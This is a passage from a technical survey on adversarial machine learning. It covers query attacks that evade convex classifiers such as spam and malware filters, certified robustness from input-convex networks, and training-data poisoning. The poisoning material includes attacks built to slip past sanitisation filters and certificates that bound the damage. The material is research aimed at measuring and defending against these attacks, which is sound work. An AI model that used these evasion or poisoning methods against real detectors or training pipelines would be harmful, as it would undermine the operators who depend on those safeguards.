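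To evade detection, an attacker has to move an input from the region the classifier flags into the region it lets through. If the region it lets through is convex, minimising the norm of the change is a convex program, so the attacker cannot get stuck at a bad local minimum. If the flagged region is convex instead, the region outside it is generally not convex, and the attacker can get stuck. For example, an attacker who starts at 0 and has to leave the interval from −1 to 2 has two local minima, at distances 1 and 2.

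Leaving is still easy if the flagged region is a polytope whose faces the attacker knows. Let the region be the set of points with aᵢ·x < bᵢ for every face i. To get out, the attacker only has to break one of these inequalities. Breaking inequality i means raising aᵢ·x by the slack bᵢ − aᵢ·x, which costs the slack divided by the dual norm of aᵢ. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore

the minimum over i of (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/‖aᵢ‖*.

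In the triangle with faces x₁ = −2, x₂ = −2 and 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, the origin is at distance 2 from each of the first two faces in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The third face has slack 12 at the origin, so its distance is 12/4 = 3 in ℓ1, 12/5 = 2.4 in ℓ2 and 12/7 ≈ 1.71 in ℓ∞. An attacker who makes the smallest change that leaves the triangle therefore crosses the third face under ℓ∞ and one of the first two under ℓ1 or ℓ2.

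The formula is less useful when the polytope has too many faces to list. The ℓ1 ball in 100 dimensions, for example, has 2^100 faces. For curved regions, the difficulty can depend on the norm. The S-lemma gives an efficient way to find the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that leaves an ellipsoid. With the ℓ∞ norm, even checking that a box lies inside an ellipsoid is NP-hard, because it means maximising a convex quadratic over the box.

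### An attacker who sees only yes or no

Lowd and Meek consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker can submit any input but learns only whether the classifier flags it. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it lets through. A weighted ℓ1 distance, Σ cᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, measures how much the attacker loses by replacing x with x′. The weights can differ between features, so a spammer can give the product's name a larger weight than any other word.

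An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers generally cannot find the minimal adversarial cost exactly, so the goal is a *(1+ε)-approximation*, an input that evades the classifier and has a cost of at most 1 + ε times that minimum. The number of queries measures the difficulty, and an attack is efficient if that number is polynomial.

Without structure in the classifier, the attacker may need to try almost every input. For example, a filter on n yes-or-no features might let through exactly two messages. If the attacker knows only the one it likes less, it can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

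Lowd and Meek prove that, for every ε > 0, an attacker can evade a linear classifier with continuous features at a cost within a factor of 1+ε of the minimum. The number of queries required is polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Under a weighted ℓ1 cost, the minimum-cost attack changes only the feature with the largest ratio |wᵢ|/cᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight in the classifier and cᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit, so the attacker needs only approximate values of these ratios.

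Yes-or-no features are harder because each can change only once, and the attacker may need to combine several changes. Even deciding whether a given feature can affect the decision is NP-complete. This hardness doesn't protect the filter when all changes count equally, because the attacker can then evade it with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries.

### Why the norm decides the number of queries

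*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the problem to *convex-inducing* classifiers, which have at least one convex region. These include spherical anomaly detectors, intersections of half-spaces, and quadratic classifiers whose matrix has eigenvalues of only one sign. Reconstructing a general convex region takes exponentially many queries, but the attacker only needs to find one point across the boundary that is close to the original input.

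If the flagged region is convex and the cost is ℓ1, at most 2D queries to the classifier are enough to determine whether an ℓ1 ball of a given radius contains an unflagged point, where D is the number of features. The ball has 2D corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of them. If the classifier flags every corner, then by convexity it flags the whole ball, and the minimal cost is at least the radius. If it leaves any corner unflagged, the minimal cost is at most the radius.

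A binary search over the radius does the rest. Given a lower bound C⁺ > 0 and an upper bound C⁻ on the minimal cost, each step tests their geometric mean, which halves the logarithm of their ratio. The number of steps is

L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

If the bounds start a factor of 1,000 apart and ε is 0.1, then L = 7, and 1,400 queries are enough for 100 features. Nelson and colleagues also give a search whose query count grows like L + D√L instead of DL. The saving is modest at ordinary accuracies. For ε = 0.01, the worst case falls from 2,000 queries to about 1,600. No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, unless the initial bounds are already close enough.

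The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so the number of queries needed is completely different. Suppose the classifier has flagged every query closer to x than distance 1 and let through every query farther away. It may be flagging the entire ball of radius 1, or only the convex hull of the flagged queries. In the second case, some points closer to x than distance 1 are not flagged wherever the queries leave a gap. If a direction from x is at an angle of more than φ from every flagged query, the boundary in that direction could be as close to x as cos φ.

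To rule out a cost below 1/(1 + ε), the attacker needs a flagged query within the angle arccos(1/(1 + ε)) of every direction. For ε = 0.1 this angle is about 25°. In two dimensions eight queries suffice, but the number needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with the dimension. Nelson and colleagues derive a lower bound of

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

for any fixed ε smaller than C⁻/C⁺ − 1. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10^37 queries. Even getting within a factor of 2 can take 1.3 million.

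A much weaker approximation takes few queries. The ℓ1 ball contains an ℓ2 ball smaller by a factor of √D, so a search along the coordinate axes gets within a factor of just over √D of the minimum ℓ2 cost, or 10 for 100 features. For ℓ∞ costs the factor is D. Any method that guarantees an ℓ∞ cost below twice the minimum needs exponentially many queries, about 7 × 10^16 for 100 features and ε = 0.1, again unless the starting bounds are already close. Nelson and colleagues do not determine whether factors between 2 and D can be achieved efficiently.

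### When the target region is convex

If the set of inputs the classifier accepts is convex, the corner test no longer works, because the set may touch the ℓ1 ball in the middle of a face and miss every corner. But finding a point in a convex set is a convex program, and the attacker can solve it without knowing where the set's boundary is.

Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method from Bertsimas and Vempala (2004) to test whether the target region contains any point with cost at most a given C. A random walk inside the region, guided by yes-or-no answers, produces roughly uniform samples, whose average lies near the region's centre. If no sample has cost at most C, a subgradient of the cost at the average gives a half-space that contains every point with lower cost than the average. The method keeps only the part of the region inside that half-space, which with high probability has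 at most two-thirds of the volume. After a number of cuts proportional to D, up to logarithmic factors, either a sample has cost at most C or there is very probably no such point.

Each cut takes on the order of D samples and each sample on the order of D³ steps, so the search takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithms. The method works for every convex cost, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞, provided that the target region contains a small ball and the attacker can compute separating half-spaces for the cost. For 100 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁰, so the attack is efficient only in theory.

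| Attacker's task | Region known | Yes-or-no answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a convex region, any convex cost | Convex program | Order D⁵, randomised |
| Leave a convex region, ℓ1 cost | Search along 2D directions | At most 2DL |
| Leave a convex region, ℓ2 cost | Formula for known faces; S-lemma for ellipsoids | Exponential for every fixed ε |
| Leave a convex region, ℓ∞ cost | Formula for known faces; NP-hard for ellipsoids | Exponential for ε < 1 |

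The upper bounds on queries assume, in the attacker's favour, that the classifier stays fixed, that its answers contain no noise and that the attacker can submit any feature vector. A real spammer has to write an email that produces the desired vector, which Nelson and colleagues describe as generally difficult. The exponential lower bounds concern the worst classifier in the family, so they don't guarantee that any particular classifier takes that many queries to evade. A linear classifier is also convex-inducing, and an attacker who has estimated its weights can directly compute the smallest ℓ2 change that evades it.

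### A convex network for the learner

The same geometry can give the learner a certificate. Spammers want the filter to mistake spam for legitimate mail, not the reverse, so the learner may need guarantees for only one class. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) design classifiers for this asymmetric setting in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*.

Let the score f be a convex function of the input, and let the classifier flag x when f(x) > 0. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so for any change δ,

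f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖* ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as

‖δ‖ < f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖*.

No change smaller than this radius can get a flagged input past the classifier. The radius equals the exact margin for a linear score and is a lower bound on the smallest successful change for other convex scores. Where the score is not differentiable, a subgradient can replace the gradient. Computing the radius takes one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient, whichever norm the attacker uses.

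Two scores that define the same decision region can give bounds of different tightness. Suppose the classifier flags everything outside the unit disc, and x = (3, 0), so the true ℓ2 distance from x to the disc is 2. The score ‖x‖₂² − 1 has value 8 and gradient (6, 0) at x, so the bound is 8/6, or about 1.33. The score ‖x‖₂ − 1 has value 2 and a gradient of length 1, so the bound is 2, the true distance.

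Pfrommer and colleagues make f a neural network with the *input-convex* architecture that Amos and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each hidden unit computes max(0, z), where z is a sum of the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, plus any linear function of the original input. Each of these steps preserves convexity, so the output is convex in x. It isn't convex in the weights, because weights from successive layers multiply each other, so the learner loses the guarantee of globally optimal training. In exchange, the attack problem becomes easy to solve for one class.

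Because the attack is a convex program, the learner could also compute the exact minimal cost. For an input-convex network and an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ cost, this is a linear program, with one variable per hidden unit and two inequalities in place of each max(0, z). The tangent formula is faster to compute but gives a somewhat looser bound. An attacker who queries the network can use the polynomial search for a convex target, but no search can find an attack inside the certified radius.

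### The class without a certificate

If the network lets an input through, an attacker has to move it out of the convex region where f is at or below zero. To certify the input, the learner must show that f stays at or below zero over the whole ball, which requires maximising a convex function. The tangent is not enough for this because it gives a lower bound on f, and the learner needs an upper bound.

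The learner could still find the worst ℓ1 change by checking the 2D corners of the ball, where D is the input dimension. Finding the worst ℓ∞ change is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, because the networks that encode MAX-CUT need only non-negative output weights and are therefore convex in the input.

The learner can choose which class to certify by swapping the labels before training. Giving each class its own convex score would not certify both, because the decision would then depend on the difference of two convex functions, which may be neither convex nor concave. With several classes, Pfrommer and colleagues suggest making the sensitive class's score convex and all the others concave, so that the sensitive class's score minus any other is convex. Alternatively, a convex network can separate malware from clean files, and an ordinary network can then classify the malware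 by type.

Requiring a convex region also limits what the classifier can represent. If harmless inputs form a ring around the harmful ones, any convex set that contains the harmless inputs also contains the harmful ones. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore sometimes feed the network the features φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average input and the absolute value applies to each coordinate. The score is convex in these features but need not be convex in x. The certified radius is divided by the largest factor by which φ can stretch a distance, which is at most 2 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞.

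### Accuracy and certified radii

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the networks on four two-class problems: handwritten 3s and 8s, malware files drawn as 512 × 512 images, shirts and T-shirts, and small photographs of cats and dogs. A classifier that flags every input has an infinite one-sided certified radius, so before comparing radii they set each method's threshold to make it about equally accurate on both classes.

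In ℓ1, the certified radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods on all four problems. On the malware images, they were about 100 times as large as those of *randomised smoothing*, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each input and certifies the majority answer with high probability. In ℓ2, they were generally slightly smaller than those of smoothing with Gaussian noise. In ℓ∞, a network designed for that norm did much better on the digits and the shirts, but little better than guessing on cats and dogs.

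The dual norm probably explains this pattern. The ℓ1 radius is the score divided by the gradient's largest absolute entry, which tends to shrink when the decision depends on many pixels. For the ℓ∞ radius, the divisor is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which tends to grow with image size.

The times below are in seconds per input. α,β-CROWN is a general network verifier, and its time is for checking a single radius. The Cayley method builds networks from layers that cannot increase ℓ2 distances.

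| Method | Digits | Malware | Shirts | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing, Gaussian noise | 2.2 | 112 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Cayley layers | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |

Without an attack, accuracy was high on the digits and the malware, where the networks needed no extra features. On cats and dogs, a network convex in the raw pixels reached a test accuracy of only 57.3% when cats were the certified class and 63.9% when dogs were, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the extra features raised accuracy but generally reduced the certified radii.

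The trained networks fitted only 73.4% and 77.2% of the training images, although some input-convex network fits them all. Pfrommer and colleagues tried to reconstruct each cat as a weighted average of the 5,000 dogs, and each dog from the cats, and never came closer than an ℓ1 distance of 52. A convex region can therefore contain all the images of one class and none of the other. They also prove that random points are separable in this way with probability 1 if there are at least as many dimensions as points. That theorem doesn't cover the cats and dogs, which have 3,072 dimensions and 10,000 images, and their lower bound on this probability for fewer dimensions is practically zero at this size.

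Each pixel in the malware images is one byte scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a certificate with an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to any r bytes, to within rounding. It does not cover reordering unrelated instructions, which can alter many bytes without changing the program's behaviour. The classifier was tested on separating one family of malware from a mixture of 24 others. The test contained no clean software, because licences generally prevent researchers from distributing it, so the accuracy does not measure how well the classifier detects malware among ordinary files.

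## Bounding the damage from poisoned training data

So far the attacker has changed inputs after training. An attacker who poisons the training data faces a bilevel problem. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid solving it by computing an upper bound on the damage. Computing this bound takes only convex optimisation if the loss is convex in the model parameters θ and the worst single example is easy to find.

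A learner who trains on everything cannot have a useful bound, since in some cases one extreme example can move the model anywhere. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore assume that the learner first deletes outliers. The *feasible set* F contains the labelled examples (x, y) that survive this filter. They combine two filters, both based on the average input μᵧ of each class y, called its centroid:

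- The *sphere defence* keeps an example if ‖x − μᵧ‖₂ ≤ rᵧ, so it deletes anything too far from its own centroid.
- The *slab defence* keeps an example if |(x − μᵧ)·(μᵧ − μ₋ᵧ)| ≤ sᵧ. It measures distance only along the line between the two centroids, which is the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

An *oracle defence* (unrelated to the attack oracle) uses the true centroids, which a real learner doesn't have. If an attack succeeds even against this defence, that suggests real learners are vulnerable too.

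### From future loss to a convex bound

With n clean examples and εn poisoned ones, three steps lead from the loss on future data to something computable:

1. Replace the average loss on future data with the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Add the total loss on the poison, divided by n. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Assume that the filter deletes no clean examples that matter, so that the learner in effect trains on all the clean data and whatever poison lies in F.

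The result is the training loss, which the learner minimises. The attacker can therefore make it no larger than

M = max over poison in F of min over θ of (1/n)(total clean loss + total poison loss).

Step 2 is a true inequality, but steps 1 and 3 are approximations, and M bounds the damage only if both are good. Learning theory limits the error in step 1. If ‖θ‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖x‖₂ ≤ R, then with probability 1 − δ the two averages differ for the hinge and logistic losses by at most

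ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.03 if ρR = 1 and 0.3 if ρR = 10. Step 3 is harder to judge. The example thresholds that Steinhardt and colleagues give delete 30% of the data, which is a lot to treat as harmless.

In the definition of M, the learner chooses θ after seeing the poison. Making the learner move first can only help the attacker, so M is at most the minimum over θ of

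U(θ) = average clean loss + ε × (max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)).

For a fixed θ, the attacker does the most damage by adding εn copies of the single worst example. U is convex in θ because a maximum of convex functions is convex. It also bounds M at every θ, so a learner who stops minimising U early still has a certificate.

The swap loosens the bound very little here. If the attacker could add fractional copies of examples, the training loss would be linear in the amounts, and the minimax theorem would make the two sides equal. The swap can loosen the bound more in other settings. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026), which studies regressions that serve as database indexes, lists it as one of two approximations that loosen its bound.

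### Regret and the candidate attack

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U by *online learning*, in which a learner picks θ in each round and only then sees that round's loss function. The learner's *regret* is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single θ in hindsight. Their algorithm runs for εn rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. Find the example in F with the largest loss at the current θ, and add it to a candidate attack.
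2. Compute U(θ), and keep the lowest value so far, U*.
3. Move θ against the gradient of the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new example.

The algorithm produces a certificate, U*, and a set of poisoned examples. Proposition 1 shows that if the loss is convex, M lies between the training loss these poisoned examples cause and U*, and these two bounds differ by at most the average regret.

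In the proof, each round's loss function is the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new example. That example is the worst one at the current θ, so the learner's loss in the round is U(θ), which is at least U*. For any fixed θ, the average of these loss functions over all εn rounds equals the training loss on the clean data plus the candidate attack. The attack forces a loss equal to the minimum of this training loss over θ, so the average regret is at least U* minus that minimum.

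Over T rounds, the average regret shrinks like 1/√T, or like (log T)/T in favourable cases. With 13,007 clean examples and 30% as many poisoned ones, T is 3,902.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose half the clean examples are (1, +1) and half are (−1, −1). The filter keeps every example with |x| ≤ 1, and the model has a single weight θ between −2 and 2. With the hinge loss, the average clean loss is max(0, 1 − θ), and the worst example in F has loss 1 + |θ|. Therefore

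U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + |θ|).

For ε below 1, this is lowest at θ = 1, where it equals 2ε. An attacker who puts all the poison at (1, −1) attains the certificate, because the training loss is then max(0, 1 − θ) + ε max(0, 1 + θ), which also has a minimum of 2ε at θ = 1.

Yet the learned model, θ = 1, has zero loss on the clean data. The 2ε comes entirely from loss on the poison, which entered the bound in step 2. No attack inside this F can raise the learned model's clean loss. The clean loss falls with slope −1 until θ reaches 1, and the poison can change the slope by at most ε, so the learner always ends at θ = 1 or above.

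The certificate is much tighter when the learner fits the poison. With ε = 0.1 and the wider filter |x| ≤ 11, the certificate is 1.1, at θ = 0. If the attacker puts the poison at (10.1, −1), the poison's slope is 1.01, just enough to outweigh the clean data. The learner then settles at θ = −1/10.1, where the poison has zero loss, the clean loss is 1.099 and the model gets every clean example wrong. With a filter at |x| ≤ 9, the same amount of poison could do no damage, although the certificate would still be 1.0.

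### Experiments with the certificate

For the sphere and slab filters, finding the worst example means solving one convex problem for each label, minimising y(θ·x) under one quadratic and two linear constraints. Steinhardt and colleagues trained support vector machines on two image collections, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network), and on text, including the IMDB film reviews. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, so a bound on its average also bounds the error rate.

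| Data set | Centroids in the filter | Poison | Error without poison | Error under attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | – |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | – |

On the images with true centroids, the candidate attack nearly matched the certificate, as Proposition 1 predicts. Most of its poison was close to a single point on the boundary of F. Two older attacks did worse. Copying clean examples with the opposite label was too weak, and gradient steps on the test loss seemed to get stuck at local optima.

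Both the upper bound and the attack are harder to compute for text. Word counts must be whole numbers, which turns the search for the worst example into an integer quadratic program. Dropping that requirement gives a relaxation, so the upper bound remains valid, but the resulting examples have fractional word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues used an integer solver on the Enron email collection and random rounding on IMDB, which was too large for the solver. The gap between bound and attack grew, but 750 fake reviews still nearly doubled the error on IMDB. Its 89,527 features include many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room inside F without separating the classes any further.

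### Filters that learn from poisoned data

The last two rows of the table describe a learner who estimates the centroids from all the data, including the poison. The attacker can then shift a centroid to one side, which rotates the slab and lets through examples far outside the original F. This attack fails when there is little poison, and with up to 5% poison the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was still only 0.12.

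Such a filter also breaks the duality behind Proposition 1, because a mixture of two permitted attacks may not be permitted. For example, a single class in one dimension might have clean data centred at 0 and 30% as much poison as clean data, with a filter that keeps everything within distance 1 of the overall mean. If the attacker puts all the poison at 1.3, the mean moves to 0.3 and the filter keeps the poison. By symmetry, it also keeps the poison if all of it is at −1.3. But if the attacker puts half at each point, the mean stays at 0 and the filter removes all of the poison.

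The worst attack now needs more than copies of one example. For the hinge loss, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct points suffice, two in each class. Once the amount of poison at each point is fixed, the constraints depend only on the inner products of seven vectors: the four points, the two clean centroids and θ. The attack can then be found by solving a semidefinite program with a 7 × 7 matrix. The researchers try random divisions of the poison and keep the most damaging one. This search could miss the true maximum, so the resulting bound is an estimate.

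A non-convex loss also voids the certificate. M bounds only the lowest training loss that the learner could reach, and an attacker might place the poison so that training stops at a local minimum with a loss above M.

The calculation also needs the clean data without the poisoned points, which a learner under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. Computing a global bound on the bilevel problem directly would avoid the slack from step 2, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) suggests using such bounds as certificates.

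### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five filters, each fitted to the poisoned data. Two were the sphere and the slab. The other three delete examples with a high loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples far from the low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker added at most 3% poisoned data. The attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever filter the learner used.

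Koh and colleagues propose concentrating the poison in a few distinct points. With the hinge loss, poisoned examples affect the learned parameters only through the sum of their gradients, and an example with positive loss contributes −yx. The attacker can therefore replace all such examples in a class with copies of their average, which stays inside F if F is fixed and convex for each class. Two distinct points, one per class, can then reproduce any attack on a support vector machine, and Koh and colleagues prove the same for logistic regression. The copies also pass a nearest-neighbour filter, because they are each other's neighbours.

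An attacker can also choose *decoy parameters*, which have a high test error but a low training loss, and then search for poison that would lead the learner to them. This avoids the waste in the one-dimensional example, where the poison at (1, −1) had a loss of 2 and the clean data had none. It also gets past filters that remove high-loss points, since the poison can have a low loss under the resulting model.

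A heavier penalty on large weights limits the influence of any single example, but Koh and colleagues found that it can also make the learner more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the poisoned examples. The earlier certificates still held. On MNIST-1-7, Koh and colleagues' gradient-based attack had no appreciable effect with up to 3% poisoned data.

### Robust gradients

A learner can instead judge each example by how strongly its gradient would move the parameters. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the learner trains as usual, computes the gradient of the loss on each example at the trained parameters, and subtracts the average gradient. The learner then finds the direction in which these centered gradients vary most, deletes the examples whose centered gradients are largest in that direction, and trains again. It repeats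 this until the variance is acceptably small.

Suppose the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. To shift the average gradient by Δ, a fraction ε of poisoned examples must have gradients about Δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If the total variance stays of order σ², then Δ is at most of order σ√ε, whatever the number of parameters. Filtering gradients by length is much weaker. In d dimensions, clean gradients can have length σ√d, and poisoned gradients of the same length can shift the average by εσ√d. For 1% poison and the 5,116 features of the Enron data, that is about 0.7σ, compared with about 0.1σ when the variance is bounded.

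Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, the method finds parameters at which the gradient of the true expected loss f is small, of order σ√ε plus the error γ of the underlying training algorithm. This holds even for non-convex losses, but there the parameters may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. For a convex loss, the tangent inequality gives

f(θ) − f(θ*) ≤ ∇f(θ)·(θ − θ*),

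so a small gradient implies a small excess loss. If the permitted parameters form a convex set of radius r, the excess is of order (σ√ε + γ)r.

On the Enron dataset, against the attacks of Koh and colleagues, the method's worst error at 1% poison was 7.3%, while the other defences' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% poison its worst error rose to 13.5%, because some poisoned examples were classified correctly at first and so had a zero gradient. The method could detect them only after the learner had removed the other poisoned examples and retrained. On the six attacks where this happened, a third round of deletion reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

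This guarantee applies directly to future data and needs no separate clean data set, but its constants are unspecified, so a learner can't use it to calculate a numerical bound for a particular data set. It can also be weak. For linear classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss, the excess is of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, or about 0.32 before constants when 1% of the data is poisoned.

Convexity also helps when many machines compute the gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) bounds how much the trained model can change when one training example changes, which in turn limits the gap between training and test loss. For a smooth convex loss with a small enough step size, a gradient step never moves two parameter vectors further apart. The paper finds that poisoned data damage generalisation less than machines that send arbitrary vectors do, because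 a poisoned example still produces a gradient of the loss.

### Attackers who adapt during training

Some systems keep learning from users after deployment, so an attacker can watch the model change and choose each bad example in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates that bound the damage in this case. In each round, the learner updates θ using one new example z, which comes from the attacker with probability ε. The attacker can use the whole history and tries to maximise the long-run average of some harm h(θ).

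To get a bound, choose any function λ of the parameters. Let B be the largest value, over every θ and every permitted bad example, of

h(θ) + (expected λ after the next update) − λ(θ).

As long as λ doesn't keep growing, the long-run average harm cannot exceed B. When the changes in λ are added up over many rounds, all but the first and last values cancel, and the contribution of those two values to the average shrinks toward zero.

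Suppose the learner tracks a mean by replacing θ with 0.9θ + 0.1z after each data point z. The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the harm is θ². The attacker supplies z with probability 0.1 and must keep |z| ≤ 1. Without an attack, the average harm is 0.053. An attacker who always sends z = 1 raises it to 0.062, and one who always pushes θ further from zero raises it to about 0.07. Choosing λ(θ) = 6.33θ² gives B = 0.079, an upper bound on the average harm that any such attacker can cause, even one that adapts its choices as θ changes.

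For mean estimation with Gaussian data, finding the best quadratic λ is a convex program. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the problem contains products of unknowns, which Bose and colleagues replaced with linear inequalities, loosening the bound. They computed certificates for image classification with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and also tested a linear model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the images, the attacks they tried always did less harm than the certified bound. The calculation requires the clean distribution, so they tuned the learner on related tasks, such as telling 4 from 9 before it had to tell 1 from 7. They left deep learning to future work.

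### Following the training run

Training a non-convex model may not find the global minimum, so a certificate cannot depend on finding it. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead follow the training algorithm and keep an interval for each parameter that contains every value the attacker could have produced so far. At each step, they bound all possible gradients, given those intervals and up to a set number of poisoned examples in the batch, and widen the intervals to match. After training, they bound the worst prediction over all parameters in the intervals. If the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the learner must also clip each gradient to a maximum size.

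With simple interval arithmetic, each pass through the network takes at most four times as much computation as usual, and total training time typically less than doubles. The larger drawback is that the computed bounds are loose. For the loss ½(θ − z)² with step size 0.02, an exact step multiplies the distance between any two values of θ by 0.98. The interval method combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient, although these cannot occur together, so it multiplies the width of the interval by 1.02. After 100 steps without any further poison, the true range has shrunk to 13% of its starting width, while the computed range has grown to about seven times its starting width. The method therefore works for convex losses but does not benefit from their convexity.

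The bounds also weaken as networks get deeper or wider, and useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned a retinal scan classifier on a disease absent from its original training data. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approach to differential privacy and to removing data from a trained model.

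Deep Partition Aggregation is a cruder method, but it gives stronger certificates if the learner has enough compute to train many models. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can change only one vote, so poisoning can't overturn a large enough majority, whatever loss the models use. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their intervals certified more than this vote, which used 3,000 models.

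## Computing the best poisoning attack exactly

The minimax certificate for poisoned data is loose partly because it counts the learner's loss on the poison as damage. An exact calculation would count only the loss on clean data. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L_clean(θ̂) over the poison, where θ̂ minimises L_clean(θ) + L_poison(θ) + λ‖θ‖₂².

L_clean and L_poison are total losses, and λ is the learner's penalty on large weights. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* describes poisoning as harder than attacking a finished model, because the attacker's optimization problem includes the learning algorithm.

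### From two levels to one

If the loss is convex and differentiable, the gradient of the learner's total loss is zero at θ̂ exactly when θ̂ is a global minimum. The attacker can therefore replace the inner minimisation with a system of equations, one per parameter, and choose the poison and θ̂ together. If the loss has kinks or the learner has constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions replace these equations. This approach would fail for a non-convex loss, because the equations also hold at saddle points and poor local minima.

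Mei and Zhu used this method in 2015 to attack support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as a general option for certain convex learners.

A learner with a convex loss can have more than one optimal model. Suppose the clean data are a single example (1, +1), the poison is (x, −1), and the learner minimises the hinge loss without a penalty. At x = 0.99, the best weight is 1 and the clean loss is 0. At x = 1.01, the best weight is about −0.99 and the clean loss is 1.99. At x = 1, every weight from −1 to 1 is optimal, so the damage depends on how the learner breaks the tie.

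A squared penalty with λ > 0 makes the learner's optimum unique. Without one, the learner may have several optima, and Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, choose among them in the attacker's favour, which is the safe assumption for a certificate. Their algorithm covers the hinge loss, but they prove only that it converges to stationary points, which need not be the worst attacks.

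### Products of poison and weights

The single-level problem is still not convex, because the poison's features multiply the model's weights. Take the squared loss with λ = 1, one clean example (1, +1) and one poisoned example (x, −1), where x is between −5 and 5. Setting the learner's gradient to zero gives

2w + x²w + x = 1, so w = (1 − x)/(2 + x²).

The clean loss, (1 − w)², has a local maximum of 0.60 at x = −5 and its global maximum of 1.40 at x ≈ 2.73. An attacker who starts at x = −1 and repeatedly moves x in the direction that increases this loss ends at −5. Increasing x beyond 2.73 reduces the clean loss, because fitting such a large input forces w towards zero.

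Mei and Zhu originally stated that their attack cost was convex. According to a footnote by Steinhardt and colleagues, Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes its gradient attack, a local search, as surprisingly damaging even though it is not optimal. The paper suggests that learners try bounded losses, which limit the influence of any one example, but notes that these make training non-convex. Bounded losses would also invalidate the single-level reformulation, making it harder for the learner to measure how much protection they provide.

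### Isolating the hard part

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt try to solve the problem to proven optimality. The attacker adds a fixed number of examples with prescribed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖₂². With margins mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), its optimality condition is

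Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ = 2λw, where aᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)),

and the sum runs over clean and poisoned examples. The number aᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

The formula for aᵢ is a curve, and a curve is not a convex set. To remove it, Costa and colleagues use the *convex conjugate* of the logistic loss, which gives an inequality that holds for every m and every a between 0 and 1:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) + am ≥ 0.

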